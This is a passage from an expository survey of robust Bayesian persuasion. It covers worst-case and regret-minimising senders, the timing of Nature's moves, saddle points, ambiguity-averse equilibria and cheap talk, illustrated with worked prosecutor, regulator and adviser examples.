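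The prosecutor can double this by grading her evidence. In 40 percent of cases, she proves the defendant innocent. In the rest, she reports a score that equals the probability of guilt and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A judge with cutoff r then convicts with probability 0.6(1 − r). This probability is linear in r, so only the average cutoff matters. With an average of 0.5, she wins 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of her cases however Nature spreads the cutoffs.

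No signal guarantees the prosecutor a conviction rate above 30%. If Nature spreads the judges' cutoffs evenly between 0 and 1, a posterior of q leads to conviction with probability q, and the posteriors must average 0.3, so every signal wins 30% of cases. If she knew that every judge's cutoff was 0.5, she could win almost 60%, so not knowing the cutoffs roughly halves the conviction rate she can guarantee.

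The solution has the same form for other values of the prior μ₀ and the average cutoff:

| Case | Sender's posteriors | Nature's cutoffs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| r* ≤ μ₀ ≤ 1/2 | uniform on [0, 2μ₀] | 0 with probability 1 − r*/μ₀, otherwise uniform on [0, 2μ₀] | 1 − r*/(2μ₀) |
| μ₀ ≤ r* ≤ 1/2 | 0 with probability 1 − μ₀/r*, otherwise uniform on [0, 2r*] | uniform on [0, 2r*] | μ₀/(2r*) |
| μ₀ ≤ 1/2 ≤ r* | 0 with probability 1 − 2μ₀, otherwise uniform on [0, 1] | 1 with probability 2r* − 1, otherwise uniform on [0, 1] | 2μ₀(1 − r*) |
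| μ₀ > 1/2 | any distribution that puts probability at most x on posteriors up to x | 1 with probability r*, otherwise 0 | 1 − r* |

As the average judge becomes more demanding, the prosecutor clears more innocent defendants outright so that she can send stronger evidence about the others, until her scores reach 1.

With many states, the sender is also limited because the posterior expectations she produces cannot be more spread out than the states themselves. If a product's quality is uniform between 0 and 1, full disclosure gives her the even spread she wants, and she guarantees 1 − r*. If qualities cluster around a single peak, Sapiro-Gheiler shows that she can still often do best with an even spread, but over a narrower range and with extra weight at the bottom of that range. The proof covers low and high average cutoffs, but for some priors it does not cover all the cutoffs in between.

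The guarantee of 0.3 depends on a strange population of judges, in which some would convict on almost no evidence and others want near certainty. A prosecutor who can rule out both kinds knows more than the model assumes and can usually guarantee more.

### When the sender nearly knows what the receiver wants

Gradwohl and colleagues study a sender who knows the receiver's payoffs to within a very small margin of error, δ. They consider both a max-min sender and one who minimises regret. Regret is the gap between what the sender gets from a given receiver and what she could have got had she known his preferences. The regret-minimising sender makes the largest such gap, across all possible receivers, as small as possible.

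Gradwohl and colleagues prove that, as δ shrinks, either both senders' payoffs approach the standard value V(μ₀) or neither does. Both do exactly when the standard problem has an optimal signal such that, after each message, the action the sender counts on is the receiver's best choice over a full-dimensional region of beliefs, not just at a point or along an edge. (If another action gives the receiver the same payoff in every state, the sender must also be indifferent between the two at that posterior.) She can then move each posterior slightly into its region, as Hu and Weng's sender did, and lose very little. The same condition determines whether she can get arbitrarily close to the standard value when the receiver breaks ties against her.

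The original prosecutor example meets this condition, since acquittal is best for the judge at every belief below 0.5 and conviction is best at every belief above it. Almost all persuasion games meet it too, in the sense that a game whose receiver payoffs were drawn at random from a continuous distribution would fail it with probability zero.

That is only partly reassuring, because no single δ is small enough for every game, and some exceptions are quite natural. One example is Hu and Weng's judge, who would order a retrial only at a belief of exactly 0.5. Gradwohl and colleagues point out that compromises often have this feature, since evidence that leaves someone torn between two options may also make him willing to compromise.

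In another exception, a job candidate chooses who will write her references, and she is qualified with probability 1/2. The recruiter can reject her, offer a short contract or offer a long one, which are worth 0, 0.1 and 1 to her. He rejects her if he puts the probability that she is qualified below 0.75, and offers the short contract if he puts it at 0.75 or more but is not certain. If he is certain that she is qualified, he is indifferent between the two contracts. With full disclosure she gets the long contract half the time, so the standard value is 0.5.

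Now suppose the long contract may be worth slightly less to him than she thinks. If it is, he never offers it. Her best option is then to bring his belief to 0.75 two-thirds of the time and get the short contract in those cases. This gives her about 0.067 on average, so her guarantee is about 0.067 for every positive δ, however small.

### Receivers who only nearly optimise

A receiver may also surprise the sender because he settles for an action that is good enough. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, let him take any action whose expected payoff is less than δ below the best available. Let B(μ) be the set of these actions at posterior μ. The sender's worst-case payoff is then

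Σₘ τ(m) × min over a in B(μₘ) of v(a, μₘ),

where τ(m) is the probability of message m and v(a, μ) is her expected payoff from action a at posterior μ.

In the prosecutor's case, this only raises the standard of proof. The judge's expected payoff is μ if he convicts and 1 − μ if he acquits. If δ is 0.1, he may acquit at any posterior below 0.55, so the prosecutor raises the posterior after "guilty" to 0.55 and wins about 54.5% of her cases (0.3/0.55).

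In other cases, the revelation principle fails and the sender can no longer just recommend actions. Take a version of Yang and Zhang's example in which a hiker chooses between a left and a right path. Usually exactly one path is open, each equally often, but on rare occasions both are closed. The hiker and his guide each get 1 if he takes an open path and 0 otherwise. Let δ be 1, so that he may take either path unless he is certain which one is open. A guide who always reveals the state, using three messages, gets almost 1. If she can say only "go left" or "go right", she must still send one of these when both paths are closed. A hiker who hears that message can't be certain which path is open and may choose wrongly, so she gets only about 1/2.

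The guide's messages therefore have to distinguish beliefs that lead to the same best action. Yang and Zhang show that a sender needs at most one message for each pair of a best action and a set of nearly best actions. If two messages share both, she can merge them, because the same actions remain nearly best and her worst payoff after the merged message is at least the average of her worst payoffs after the original two.

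This still allows n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ messages with n actions, which is 5,120 for ten actions. A linear program finds the best signal, but its size grows exponentially with the number of actions. If there are many actions and few states, most of the pairs cannot arise at any belief. Yang and Zhang give an algorithm that finds those that can, and for any fixed number of states it runs in time polynomial in the number of actions. When there are many states as well as many actions, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the exact optimum in every case unless P = NP, but Yang and Zhang can approximate it in somewhat more than polynomial time.

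### A judge whom nobody can persuade

The maxmin rule gave the consultant no guidance, and one receiver who cannot be persuaded is enough to cause the same problem. If a third judge who never convicts joins the two from the earlier example, whose priors are 0.3 and 0.25, the rule ranks silence as highly as the cautious signal, even though that signal wins more than half the time against each of the first two.

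For this reason, *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) calls the rule "meaningless" for a sender who knows nothing about the receiver's utility. Sapiro-Gheiler avoids the problem by fixing the average cutoff, so that Nature cannot make every judge impossible to persuade. Dworczak and Pavan's sender can fall back on her conjecture. A sender with neither a fixed average cutoff nor a conjecture needs a different criterion.

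Minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, provides one. Let V(θ) be the most the sender could earn if she knew that she faced receiver θ. The regret of signal π is

R(π) = max over θ of [V(θ) − W(π, θ)],

and she chooses the signal with the lowest regret. The third judge now drops out of the problem. Even a prosecutor who recognised him would earn 0, so no signal can make her regret anything.

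A prosecutor who knew which of the other two judges she faced would earn 0.6 with the first and 0.533 with the second. The cautious signal earns 0.533 with either, so its maximum regret is 0.067. The benchmark signal earns 0.6 with the first judge and nothing with the second, so its maximum regret is 0.533. She can lower her maximum regret slightly, to about 0.059 with each judge, by using the benchmark signal with probability 1/9 and the cautious signal otherwise, with the judge seeing which one she used.

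No signal has lower regret. If the chance of meeting the sceptical judge is one in nine, every signal yields at most 0.533 on average, while an informed prosecutor would average about 0.593. The average shortfall is therefore at least 0.059, and the largest shortfall cannot be smaller than the average.

In this example, the maxmin rule looks more sensible once the hopeless judge is removed. By minimising regret, the prosecutor wins six fewer convictions per hundred from the sceptic than she would with the cautious signal, and less than one more per hundred from the other judge. She accepts this because regret counts a missed opportunity as heavily as a failure.

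The job candidate faces the opposite situation. Her max-min signal gives her 0.067 whether or not the recruiter would offer a long contract. Full disclosure gives her 0.05 if he would never offer one and at least 0.5 if he would. If she chooses full disclosure, she gives up less than 0.02 in the worst case and gains more than 0.4 in the other. Gradwohl and colleagues note that full disclosure may not minimise regret exactly either, but its regret is below 0.1, while the max-min signal's is above 0.4.

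### What it costs not to know the receiver's utility

When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so does regret, and the lowest regret a sender can achieve measures how much her ignorance lowers her payoff. Babichenko and colleagues calculate it for a seller who wants a buyer to adopt a product. Both know the prior, but the seller knows nothing about the buyer's utility, not even which states he likes.

With two states, the lowest regret the seller can guarantee is 1/2, whatever the prior. If the prior is 0.3, she achieves this with a signal that produces posteriors of 0 and 0.6 equally often. Any buyer who might adopt does so over a range of beliefs that reaches 0 or 1. If the range includes 0 or 0.6, he adopts at least half the time, so her regret is at most 1/2. If it includes neither, he adopts only at some beliefs above 0.6, and even a seller who knew his preferences would persuade him with probability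 less than 0.3/0.6 = 1/2.

Her regret can be much higher when there are more states. Babichenko and colleagues prove that with n states it is at least 1 − 2/√n, which is 0.98 for 10,000 states. In the bad case they construct, the buyer loves one state, mildly dislikes most of the others and cannot tolerate about √n of them. A seller who knows his preferences pools everything except the intolerable states, and he nearly always adopts. A seller who doesn't know them can't tell which states to exclude, so a message that covers many states almost certainly includes an intolerable one, and a message that covers few probably misses the one he loves.

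If the seller knows how the buyer ranks the states, her regret never exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37, however many states there are. To see why, suppose the states lie from worst to best along an interval of length 1, each taking up a length equal to its prior probability, and the seller reveals only whether the state is above some point y. Every buyer she could persuade has a critical point x, and he adopts after hearing "above y" if y is at least x. A seller who knew x would set y equal to x and earn 1 − x. A seller who doesn't know x earns 1 − y if y is at least x and 0 otherwise.

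She draws y at random from the interval between 0 and 1 − 1/e, with density 1/(1 − y), and tells the buyer what it is. The density exactly offsets the 1 − y she earns when she succeeds, so against a buyer with critical point x in that interval she earns

∫ (1 − y) × 1/(1 − y) dy = 1 − 1/e − x,

where the integral runs from x to 1 − 1/e. She falls short of the informed seller by exactly 1/e, whatever x is. If x is higher than 1 − 1/e, she earns nothing, but the informed seller would have earned less than 1/e too. She can improve on 1/e only if the best state has a prior probability p above 1/e, and the lowest regret is then −p ln p.

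This signal is somewhat risky for the prosecutor. A judge with a prior of 0.3 who convicts at 0.5 has a critical point of 0.4, so she wins 0.232 of her cases with him. She wins none with a judge who needs a posterior above about 0.82. Full disclosure wins 0.3 of her cases with every judge who convicts when he is sure of guilt, so it is the maxmin choice if she considers all such judges possible. But its regret is 0.7, because one of those judges might have convicted every defendant if she had said nothing. Whether she should prefer the regret-minimising signal depends on whether she takes such a lenient judge seriously.

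Knowing the ranking helps less when the product has several attributes. If the attributes are independent and the buyer likes more of each, a seller who reveals only whether all k of them are above their medians has a regret of at most 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, which is 0.75 for two attributes. If they are correlated, the lowest regret can approach 1 even with two attributes.

### When a little doubt makes the sender more truthful

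Parakhonyak and Sobolev (2025), in *Persuasion without Priors*, allow the sender to be unsure of the receiver's prior, his cutoff and even the true probabilities of the states. There are two states, good and bad, and the sender wants the receiver to adopt in both. If his prior probability of the good state is β and he adopts at posteriors of at least r, all that matters about him is his optimism

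λ = β(1 − r) / (r(1 − β)),

capped at 1. This is the largest share of bad cases in which the sender can recommend adoption and still convince him. For the original judge, it is the familiar 3/7.

Let α be the true probability of the good state, and suppose the sender always recommends adoption in the good state and does so with probability x in the bad one. If x is below λ, she recommends adoption less often than she could have and loses (1 − α)(λ − x) compared with an informed sender. If x is above λ, the receiver ignores her and she loses the informed sender's entire payoff, α + (1 − α)λ.

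A sender who knows λ but not α loses nothing, because the best signal is the same for every α. Her regret is at most 1/e if she knows α but not λ, or if she does not know α but knows the receiver's cutoff and that his prior is correct. If she knows none of these things, the bound rises to about 0.567. Nature can then pair a sceptical receiver with a high probability of the good state, so that a failed recommendation wastes as much as possible.

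The regret-minimising signal uses a continuum of messages of the form "adopt if your optimism is at least x". Equivalently, the sender can draw x at random and use the ordinary two-message signal for that x. The randomness prevents Nature from choosing a receiver who is slightly too sceptical for the message.

Parakhonyak and Sobolev also calculate how often the sender lies by recommending adoption in the bad state. A little uncertainty makes her more truthful. If the prosecutor knows that the judge's prior is 0.3, she sends "guilty" for 43 percent of innocent defendants. If his prior could be anything from 0.25 to 0.35, their formulas give an average of about 36 percent. Most of the time she uses the signal designed for the most sceptical judge, because if she sends "guilty" even slightly too often for the judge's prior, he never convicts.

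More uncertainty can reverse the effect. If the prosecutor cannot rule out any level of optimism, she sends "guilty" for about 47 percent of innocent defendants, more than if she had known the judge's prior. Protecting herself against extreme sceptics would now mean losing too much with other judges, so she gives up on judges whose optimism is below about 0.1 and takes more risks with the rest. Judges therefore gain from keeping a prosecutor slightly unsure of their views, as in Kosterina's model, but may lose if she knows nothing about them.

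### Regret depends on what else was available

The main objection to minimax regret is that adding an option the sender does not choose can change her choice among the others. Kosterina's two drug regulators can illustrate this. Regulator A has ruled out safety 0, Regulator B has ruled out safety 1, and the company does not know which it will face. The company assigns probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to safety 0, 1 and 2.

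Suppose the company can choose only between full disclosure and a trial designed for A. Full disclosure wins approval with probability 0.2 from either regulator. The trial recommends approval for every drug with safety 0 or 2 and for two-thirds of those with safety 1. It wins approval from A with probability 0.87 and never from B. The company's maximum regret is 0.67 under full disclosure and 0.2 under the trial, so it chooses the trial if it wants to minimize maximum regret.

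Now a second trial, designed for B, becomes available. It wins approval from B with probability 0.7 and never from A. Its regret is 0.87, so the company would not run it. But its availability raises the first trial's regret from 0.2 to 0.7, because the company could now have won approval from B with probability 0.7. Full disclosure still has a regret of 0.67, which is now the lowest, so the company switches to it. A maxmin company chooses full disclosure in both cases, because a signal's guarantee does not depend on which other signals are available.

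The same dependence affects what regret can measure. Parakhonyak and Sobolev extend their model to many states, with a sender who knows how likely each state is but not the receiver's prior or cutoff. As the number of states grows, her regret approaches 1, because an informed sender could leave out exactly the states that worry this particular receiver. If the informed and uninformed senders may both only recommend adoption above some quality level, as a pass-fail certificate does, her regret never exceeds 1/e. This restriction cannot raise the uninformed sender's best payoff against any receiver, so her regret falls only because the informed sender she is compared with has lost signals too.

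## Who moves first, and whether a solution exists and is unique

After listing every witness who might turn up, a sender must still decide whether to assume that they hear her evidence before they speak. Two senders with the same list can reach different guarantees, and even choose different signals, if they make different assumptions about this order. The order also determines whether a best signal exists.

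### Four orders of play

Nature can move

- after it sees the sender's message, like the witness in the earlier sentencing example
- after it sees which signal she chose but before the message comes out, as when she has to announce her investigation publicly and others reach the judge first
- at the same time as the sender, as when the judge's other sources are already fixed and she simply doesn't know what they are
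- after the message, but by choosing the receiver's prior instead of giving him information.

Dworczak and Pavan discuss the first three. When Nature moves before the message or at the same time as the sender, Nature's information is independent of the message given the state, as in Hu and Weng's model.

An example from Dworczak and Pavan's supplement, retold here with the consultant, shows when the order matters. Two states are equally likely. The client pays her twice the probability he gives to the state he thinks less likely, so she earns nothing if he is certain and almost 1 if he is almost evenly split. At exactly 0.5 he is indifferent between several actions. The best of them earns her 1 and the worst, perhaps a lawsuit, costs her 1. She conjectures that he has no other information and breaks ties in her favour. If so, she should stay silent and earn 1.

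Full disclosure gives the sender a payoff of 0 whatever Nature does, and she can't guarantee more, because Nature may reveal the state. If Nature sees her message, no other signal guarantees even 0. For example, if a message leaves the receiver's belief at 0.3, Nature can send news that moves it to 0.5 with probability 0.6 and to 0 otherwise, and the sender then loses 0.6 on average.

If Nature has to move before the message, a clue that produces a tie after one message may leave the client in doubt that benefits the sender after another. Two messages aren't enough to protect her. If they move his belief to 0.4 and 0.6, Nature can give him a clue of the same strength. Clue and message then conflict 48 percent of the time, which leaves his belief at exactly 0.5 and gives her a payoff of −1. Otherwise she gets about 0.62, so her average is −0.16. If she instead issues a score spread evenly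 between 0.4 and 0.6, no clue can bring his belief to exactly 0.5 with positive probability. She then guarantees herself 0, as with full disclosure, and gets 0.9 if her conjecture is true.

For the last order of play, suppose the client's prior can be anything strictly between 0 and 1. After any message that leaves some doubt, Nature picks the prior that makes his posterior belief exactly 0.5.

| When Nature moves | Signals that guarantee 0 | What they can earn under the conjecture |
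|---|---|---|
| After the message, adding information | Full disclosure only | 0 |
| After the signal, before the message | Full disclosure, graded scores and others | Anything below 1 |
| At the same time as the sender | Full disclosure, graded scores and others | Anything below 1 |
| After the message, choosing the prior | Full disclosure only | 0 |

The two middle rows agree in general. Dworczak and Pavan prove that a signal is worst-case optimal against a Nature that sees it if and only if it is part of an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In such an equilibrium, the sender gets exactly her full-disclosure payoff, because she can secure it by disclosing everything and Nature can hold her to it by doing the same. Conversely, if a signal guarantees the full-disclosure payoff, Nature can do no better than reveal everything, and the sender then has no reason to switch.

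The sender doesn't gain from choosing her signal at random when Nature can't see her choice, although randomising helps in some other worst-case design problems. A lottery over signals is itself a signal, whose messages include the outcome of the lottery, so she could already have chosen it.

### When the order makes no difference

The original prosecutor has to disclose everything under any of the first three orders. She differs from the consultant in which beliefs give her a low payoff. A Nature that sees the message can exploit a low payoff at any belief.

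An independent clue can't be aimed so precisely unless it almost reveals the state, in which case the receiver ends up nearly certain after almost any message. The prosecutor does badly when the judge is nearly certain of innocence, because the judge then acquits everyone, including the few who are guilty. The consultant does well when her client is nearly certain, because even a little doubt earns her something. Dworczak and Pavan show that full disclosure is the only worst-case optimal signal if the sender's payoff falls below the disclosure payoff when the receiver is nearly certain of either state. If it falls below only at intermediate beliefs, they give no general description of the solutions.

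A Bayesian solution is never strictly more informative than every robust solution when Nature sees the message, but it can be when Nature moves independently. In Dworczak and Pavan's counterexample, the robust solution moves the receiver's belief to 1/3 or 2/3. A more informative signal, which replaces the message leading to 2/3 with messages leading to 7/12 and 3/4, does equally well under the conjecture. But the sender's worst-case payoff is −1 at both new beliefs, so she gets less than she would from disclosure even if Nature reveals nothing. Nature could not have made this split itself, because any information that moves the receiver's belief after one message also moves it after the other.

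### One message for people with different priors

The order in which Nature picks a prior and the sender's message comes out matters too. If v_θ(m) is the sender's payoff when a receiver with prior θ reads message m, and τ(m) is the probability she gives to that message, her guarantee is

min over θ of Σₘ τ(m) v_θ(m)

when Nature picks the prior before the message, as in Kosterina's model, and

Σₘ τ(m) × min over θ of v_θ(m)

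when it picks the prior afterwards. The second is never larger, because Nature can change its choice from one message to the next.

In the example with two drug regulators, the company thinks safety 0 and 1 are equally likely. The blue and green messages guaranteed the company 1/2, because each regulator approved after one of them. If Nature instead chooses the regulator after seeing the message, it picks Regulator B after blue and Regulator A after green, and the drug is never approved. The signal with one approval message that both regulators follow still guarantees 11/24, which is now the most the company can get.

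*Public persuasion* (Laclau and Renou, 2016) studies a sender who addresses the same message to people with different priors. Kosterina points out that its model with a unanimity rule is equivalent to one in which Nature picks a single receiver's prior after the message. Under unanimity, the sender fails if any member objects, and different members may object to different messages. A single receiver, however, has the same prior whichever message he reads, so this order of play is too pessimistic for a sender who merely doesn't know that prior.

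Laclau and Renou's model is easier to solve, though. As in Alonso and Câmara's model, a message changes everyone's odds by the same factor, so one person's posterior determines all the others. With two states, a politician can't use one speech to convince some voters that he is further to the right than they thought and others that he is further to the left. The sender can therefore write the lowest payoff across the committee as a function of one member's posterior and take the concave envelope. This doesn't work in Kosterina's model, where the minimum applies to the signal as a whole.

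### When there is no best signal

The consultant who moves before or alongside Nature has no robust solution. Scores spread between 0.4 and 0.6 earn her 0.9 under her conjecture, and scores spread between 0.49 and 0.51 earn 0.99. Every such signal guarantees 0, and she can always earn more under her conjecture by narrowing the range further. Only silence earns 1, but it leaves the client at exactly 0.5 and guarantees −1.

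This can't happen when Nature sees the message. Before Nature replies, the sender's worst-case payoff approaches 1 as the client's belief approaches 0.5, then drops to −1. After Nature replies, it is −2μ for beliefs μ up to 0.5 and −2(1 − μ) above 0.5, which is continuous. Scores between 0.4 and 0.6 now guarantee only −0.9, so the sender gains nothing by being almost silent rather than fully silent.

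The same reasoning works in general. Nature's reply replaces the sender's payoff with the largest convex function below it, and convex functions are continuous except possibly at the edges of their domain. Dworczak and Pavan show that the limit of a sequence of worst-case optimal signals is also worst-case optimal. The payoff under the conjecture may jump up at a limit but never down, because the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favour. Therefore, at least one of the worst-case optimal signals gives the sender the highest payoff under the conjecture that any of them can achieve.

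When Nature moves independently, Dworczak and Pavan can prove that a solution exists only if the sender's worst-case payoff is continuous in the receiver's belief. Otherwise they offer a weak solution, which need only be the limit of worst-case optimal signals. For the consultant, this is silence. Silence could lower her payoff by 1, so she would be unwise to choose it. A narrow range of scores near 0.5 gives her almost all of the benefit without that risk, so she loses very little from the lack of an exact solution.

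### What a saddle point buys

A signal π* and a receiver θ* form a saddle point if

W(π*, θ*) ≥ W(π, θ*) for every signal π, and W(π*, θ) ≥ W(π*, θ*) for every admitted receiver θ.

π* guarantees W(π*, θ*) by the second condition. No signal can guarantee more, because the first condition implies that none does better against θ*. The sender can therefore solve an ordinary persuasion problem against one known receiver, and Nature gains nothing by moving second.

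In the two-state prosecutor's game, the judge with a prior of 0.2 and the signal designed for him form a saddle point. In other games, Nature may need to choose a whole population of receivers, as in Sapiro-Gheiler's game, where evenly spread cutoffs and graded evidence are best replies to each other.

A saddle point doesn't always identify which signal the sender should use. When Nature may give the receiver any information, full disclosure and a receiver who already knows the state form a saddle point. But every signal earns the sender the same payoff against this receiver, so she can solve the ordinary problem to learn what she can guarantee, but not how. She still has to find a signal for which this receiver is the worst case.

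Whether a saddle point exists also affects how valuable it is for the sender to learn more. If one exists, learning the receiver's prior might not help her, since the prior could turn out to be θ*. In a model where the unknown is a prior, Rosenthal shows that learning it is certain to help her exactly when no saddle point exists.

### Priors inferred from past decisions

Rosenthal's sender infers the possible priors from past decisions. Unlike Kosterina's sender, she has no prior of her own. She assumes the receiver's prior is correct, so it determines both how he reacts to a message and how often the message occurs.

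When a court convicts 40 percent of defendants, the prior probability of guilt could be 0.2 if past prosecutors were so zealous that only half of those convicted were guilty and everyone acquitted was innocent. It could also be 0.7 if prosecutors were so reluctant that everyone convicted was guilty and so were half of those acquitted. In general, a prior fits the data if it is an average of beliefs that would justify each action, weighted by how often people took that action.

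If there are two states and the sender prefers the actions that the receiver takes at higher beliefs, the lowest admissible prior is the worst for the sender. A higher prior makes the favourable message more frequent and raises the receiver's belief after either message. The lowest prior and the signal designed for it therefore form a saddle point, regardless of the number of actions.

In one of Rosenthal's examples, put here in terms of a school, employers offer a junior job to students whose probability of being able is at least 1/2 and a senior job if it is at least 2/3. The jobs are worth 1 and 2 to the school. In the past, a third of students got no job, a third a junior one and a third a senior one. The lowest prior that fits is

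1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 7/18.

At this prior, the school should recommend every able student and 7/22 of the others for senior jobs, and nobody for junior ones. Employers then give 7/12 of students senior jobs, so the school guarantees an average of 7/6. This exceeds the average of 1 in the data because the junior job, which an uninformed employer offers as a compromise, is a poor outcome for the school.

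### Three states and no saddle point

The company and the regulator run into difficulty again when there are two actions and three or more states. Suppose approving a drug is worth −2 to the regulator if the drug is unsafe, −1 if it is doubtful and 1 if it is safe. The company knows only that regulators approved half of all past drugs.

One prior that fits gives the three states probabilities (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). A company that knew this would recommend every safe and every doubtful drug. The regulator's expected gain from following the recommendation is then 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, so he follows it and approves half of all drugs. Another prior that fits is (0, 3/4, 1/4). Here the company would recommend every safe drug and a third of the doubtful ones, and again win approval for half of all drugs.

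Neither signal works well for both priors. If the company uses the first signal and the second prior is true, it recommends every drug, three-quarters of them doubtful, and the regulator rejects them all, even though the second prior describes a better set of drugs, with no unsafe ones. If the company uses the second signal and the first prior is true, the regulator follows the recommendation but approves only 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3 of drugs. The second signal guarantees an approval rate of at least 1/3 under every prior that fits the data.

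If the company knew the prior, it could win approval for at least half of all drugs under any prior that fits the past data, because a past signal did. Under these two priors it could win no more than half, so a saddle point would have to guarantee 1/2. But each prior has only one optimal pattern of approvals, and the two patterns differ, so no signal guarantees 1/2 and no saddle point exists. Rosenthal proves that the same conflict arises whenever there are two actions and at least three states, unless past receivers always took the sender's preferred action or never did.

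For any known prior, the optimal signal is a cutoff, as it was when the company and the regulator shared a prior. Uniqueness rules out a saddle point here, whereas with Kosterina's richer set of priors, the receiver's behaviour is unique and the guarantee still has an explicit solution.

Rosenthal doesn't give a general formula for the best signal when there is no saddle point, but shows that it may need more than two messages. In the example, approving a harmful, neutral or useful drug is worth −1, 0 or 1 to the regulator, and half of past drugs were approved. The best signal that only recommends approval or rejection recommends approving all but the harmful drugs, which guarantees 1/4.

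The company can raise its guarantee to 3/10 by using three messages. It identifies neutral drugs as neutral, and applies the label "useful" to every useful drug and one in six harmful drugs. If the regulator thinks harmful drugs are more than six times as common as useful ones, he rejects everything labelled "useful" but still approves the neutral drugs.

More data can restore the saddle point. In the case with unsafe, doubtful and safe drugs, the company needs to know only the share of unsafe drugs or the share of doubtful ones. If it learns that half of all drugs are unsafe, it can guarantee approval for the other half by recommending them. Learning the share of safe drugs would not be enough, since it is 1/4 under both priors above.

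### When every player fears the worst

In all these models, only the sender judges actions by their worst case. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (Nehama, 2017) extends the criterion to games in which every player does. Each player knows his own preferences (his type) and which types the others might be, but assigns no probabilities to those types. In a minimax equilibrium, each type of each player chooses the action with the best worst-case payoff, given what every possible type of opponent would do.

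Nehama proves that such an equilibrium always exists if players can randomise, but there are often far too many equilibria. In the longer version of the paper, Nehama (2016) describes two people who want to meet on a street with four possible meeting places. Each may start from any of the four and would rather meet nearby, but neither knows where the other starts.

Suppose the first player goes to one end of the street or the other, depending on where he starts. The second player may miss him wherever she goes. Since her worst outcome is always a missed meeting, she can go anywhere under the minimax rule, even to a place in the middle where he never goes. A plan assigns a place to each of a player's four starting points, and only 4 of the 256 possible plans send the player to the same place from every starting point. If neither player uses one of those four plans, every choice has the same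 worst outcome, so about 97 percent of all pairs of plans are equilibria.

Nehama's refinement, MINthenMAX, ranks actions by their worst outcomes and breaks ties by their best outcomes. The second player now goes to the nearer end, since she might meet the first player there. In every equilibrium without randomisation, the players share a set of meeting places, and each type goes to his favourite place in the set.

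The rule resembles Dworczak and Pavan's two steps, with the best case in place of the conjecture. Nehama shows that comparing the second-worst outcomes instead would make choices depend on irrelevant details. Alice wants to go to a concert with Bob, who will choose either Bach or Stravinsky. Meeting him at Bach is worth 2 to her, meeting him at Stravinsky 1, and missing him 0. The second-worst outcome is 2 if she chooses Bach and 1 if she chooses Stravinsky, so she chooses Bach. If she then notices that a Bob who likes Stravinsky might support either of two football teams, she counts three types of Bob. The second-worst outcome of choosing Bach falls to 0, while that of choosing Stravinsky stays at 1, so she switches to Stravinsky.

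If a player ignores such details and how the types are labelled, and never ranks an action below one that does no better against any type, the player can compare actions only by their worst and best outcomes. Among rules of this kind that respect the minimax ranking, MINthenMAX breaks the most ties, so its equilibria remain equilibria whichever of these rules the players use. But under MINthenMAX, Alice chooses Bach if ninety-nine of a hundred possible Bobs would choose Stravinsky, which is sensible only if she has no idea which Bobs are likely.

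In bilateral trade, the refinement produces a new kind of equilibrium. A buyer values an item at between 20 and 40, a seller at between 10 and 30, and they trade if the buyer's bid is at least the seller's asking price. At any single price, some buyers or sellers stay out. With two prices, 15 and 35, everyone takes part. Buyers who value the item at 35 or more bid 35 and are sure to get it, while the rest bid 15 and get it only if the seller asks for 15. Sellers who value it at 15 or less ask for 15, and the rest ask for 35. Nehama proves that no equilibrium of this game uses more than two prices. Full participation doesn't always mean more trade. A buyer at 34 and a seller at 16 would trade at a single price of 25, but with two prices the buyer bids 15 and the seller asks for 35, so they don't trade.

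Equilibria without randomisation always exist in these trading and meeting games, but other games may have no MINthenMAX equilibrium at all. Nehama's counterexample can be told as a game between an intruder and a guard. The intruder gets 0 if he stays out. If he enters, he gets 1 if the guard is resting and −1 if the guard is watching. The guard gets 0 if he watches. If he rests, one type of guard gets 1 if the intruder stays out and −2 if the intruder enters, while a more relaxed type gets 2 and −1.

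In the only minimax equilibrium, the intruder enters a third of the time, the first type of guard watches half the time, and the relaxed type always rests. Entering then gives the intruder an average payoff of 0 against the first type and 1 against the second. His worst case is 0 whatever he does, so under MINthenMAX he enters every time. But then both types of guard would watch, and he would want to stay out. If the first type watched slightly more than half the time, the intruder's worst case from entering would be negative and he would never enter. His best reply therefore jumps from always entering to never entering as that share passes one half, and such a jump can leave a game without an equilibrium.

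## Cheap talk: which equilibria survive a privately informed receiver

Most people who give advice cannot commit to a signal. A lobbyist, broker or salesperson learns the facts and then says whatever suits her, which makes the conversation cheap talk. Because she fixes no signal in advance, one cannot rank her signals by their guarantees, but one can check which equilibria survive when the receiver knows slightly more than the model assumes.

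### What a sender can gain by talking

In a cheap-talk equilibrium, the receiver knows how the sender's messages depend on the state. He updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes an action that is best for him, possibly choosing at random between equally good ones. In each state, the sender uses only messages that are at least as good for her as any other message.

In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) analyse senders who care about the receiver's action but not the state, such as a salesperson whose commission is the same whether or not the product suits the buyer. Such a sender ranks the messages the same way in every state. She would never send a message if another gave her a higher payoff, so all the messages she uses must give her the same payoff.

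This means the original prosecutor cannot persuade the judge. If he convicted after "guilty" and acquitted after "innocent", the prosecutor would say "guilty" about every defendant, and the judge would learn nothing. She gets 0 from cheap talk, compared with 0.6 under commitment.

A sender can do better when the receiver has more than two actions. In *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk*, Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky (2023) adapt an example from Lipnowski and Ravid, retold here with a minister and his adviser. The adviser knows whether the state is A or B, and the minister thinks the two are equally likely. The minister adopts policy A if he thinks the probability of state A is at least 0.6, adopts policy B if he thinks the same of state B, and otherwise does nothing. Whatever the state, the adviser gets 3 from policy A, 4 from policy B and 1 if the minister does nothing.

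If she says nothing, she gets 1. She can't always tell the truth, because if the minister believed her, "B" would give her 4 and "A" only 3, so she would always say "B". But she can make "B" less convincing by saying it always in state B and two-thirds of the time in state A. After "A", the minister is certain of state A. After "B", he gives state B a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3) = 0.6, so he is indifferent between policy B and doing nothing. If he then adopts policy B with probability 2/3, "B" gives her 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 1 = 3, the same as "A". She then has no reason to change what she says in either state, and she gets 3.

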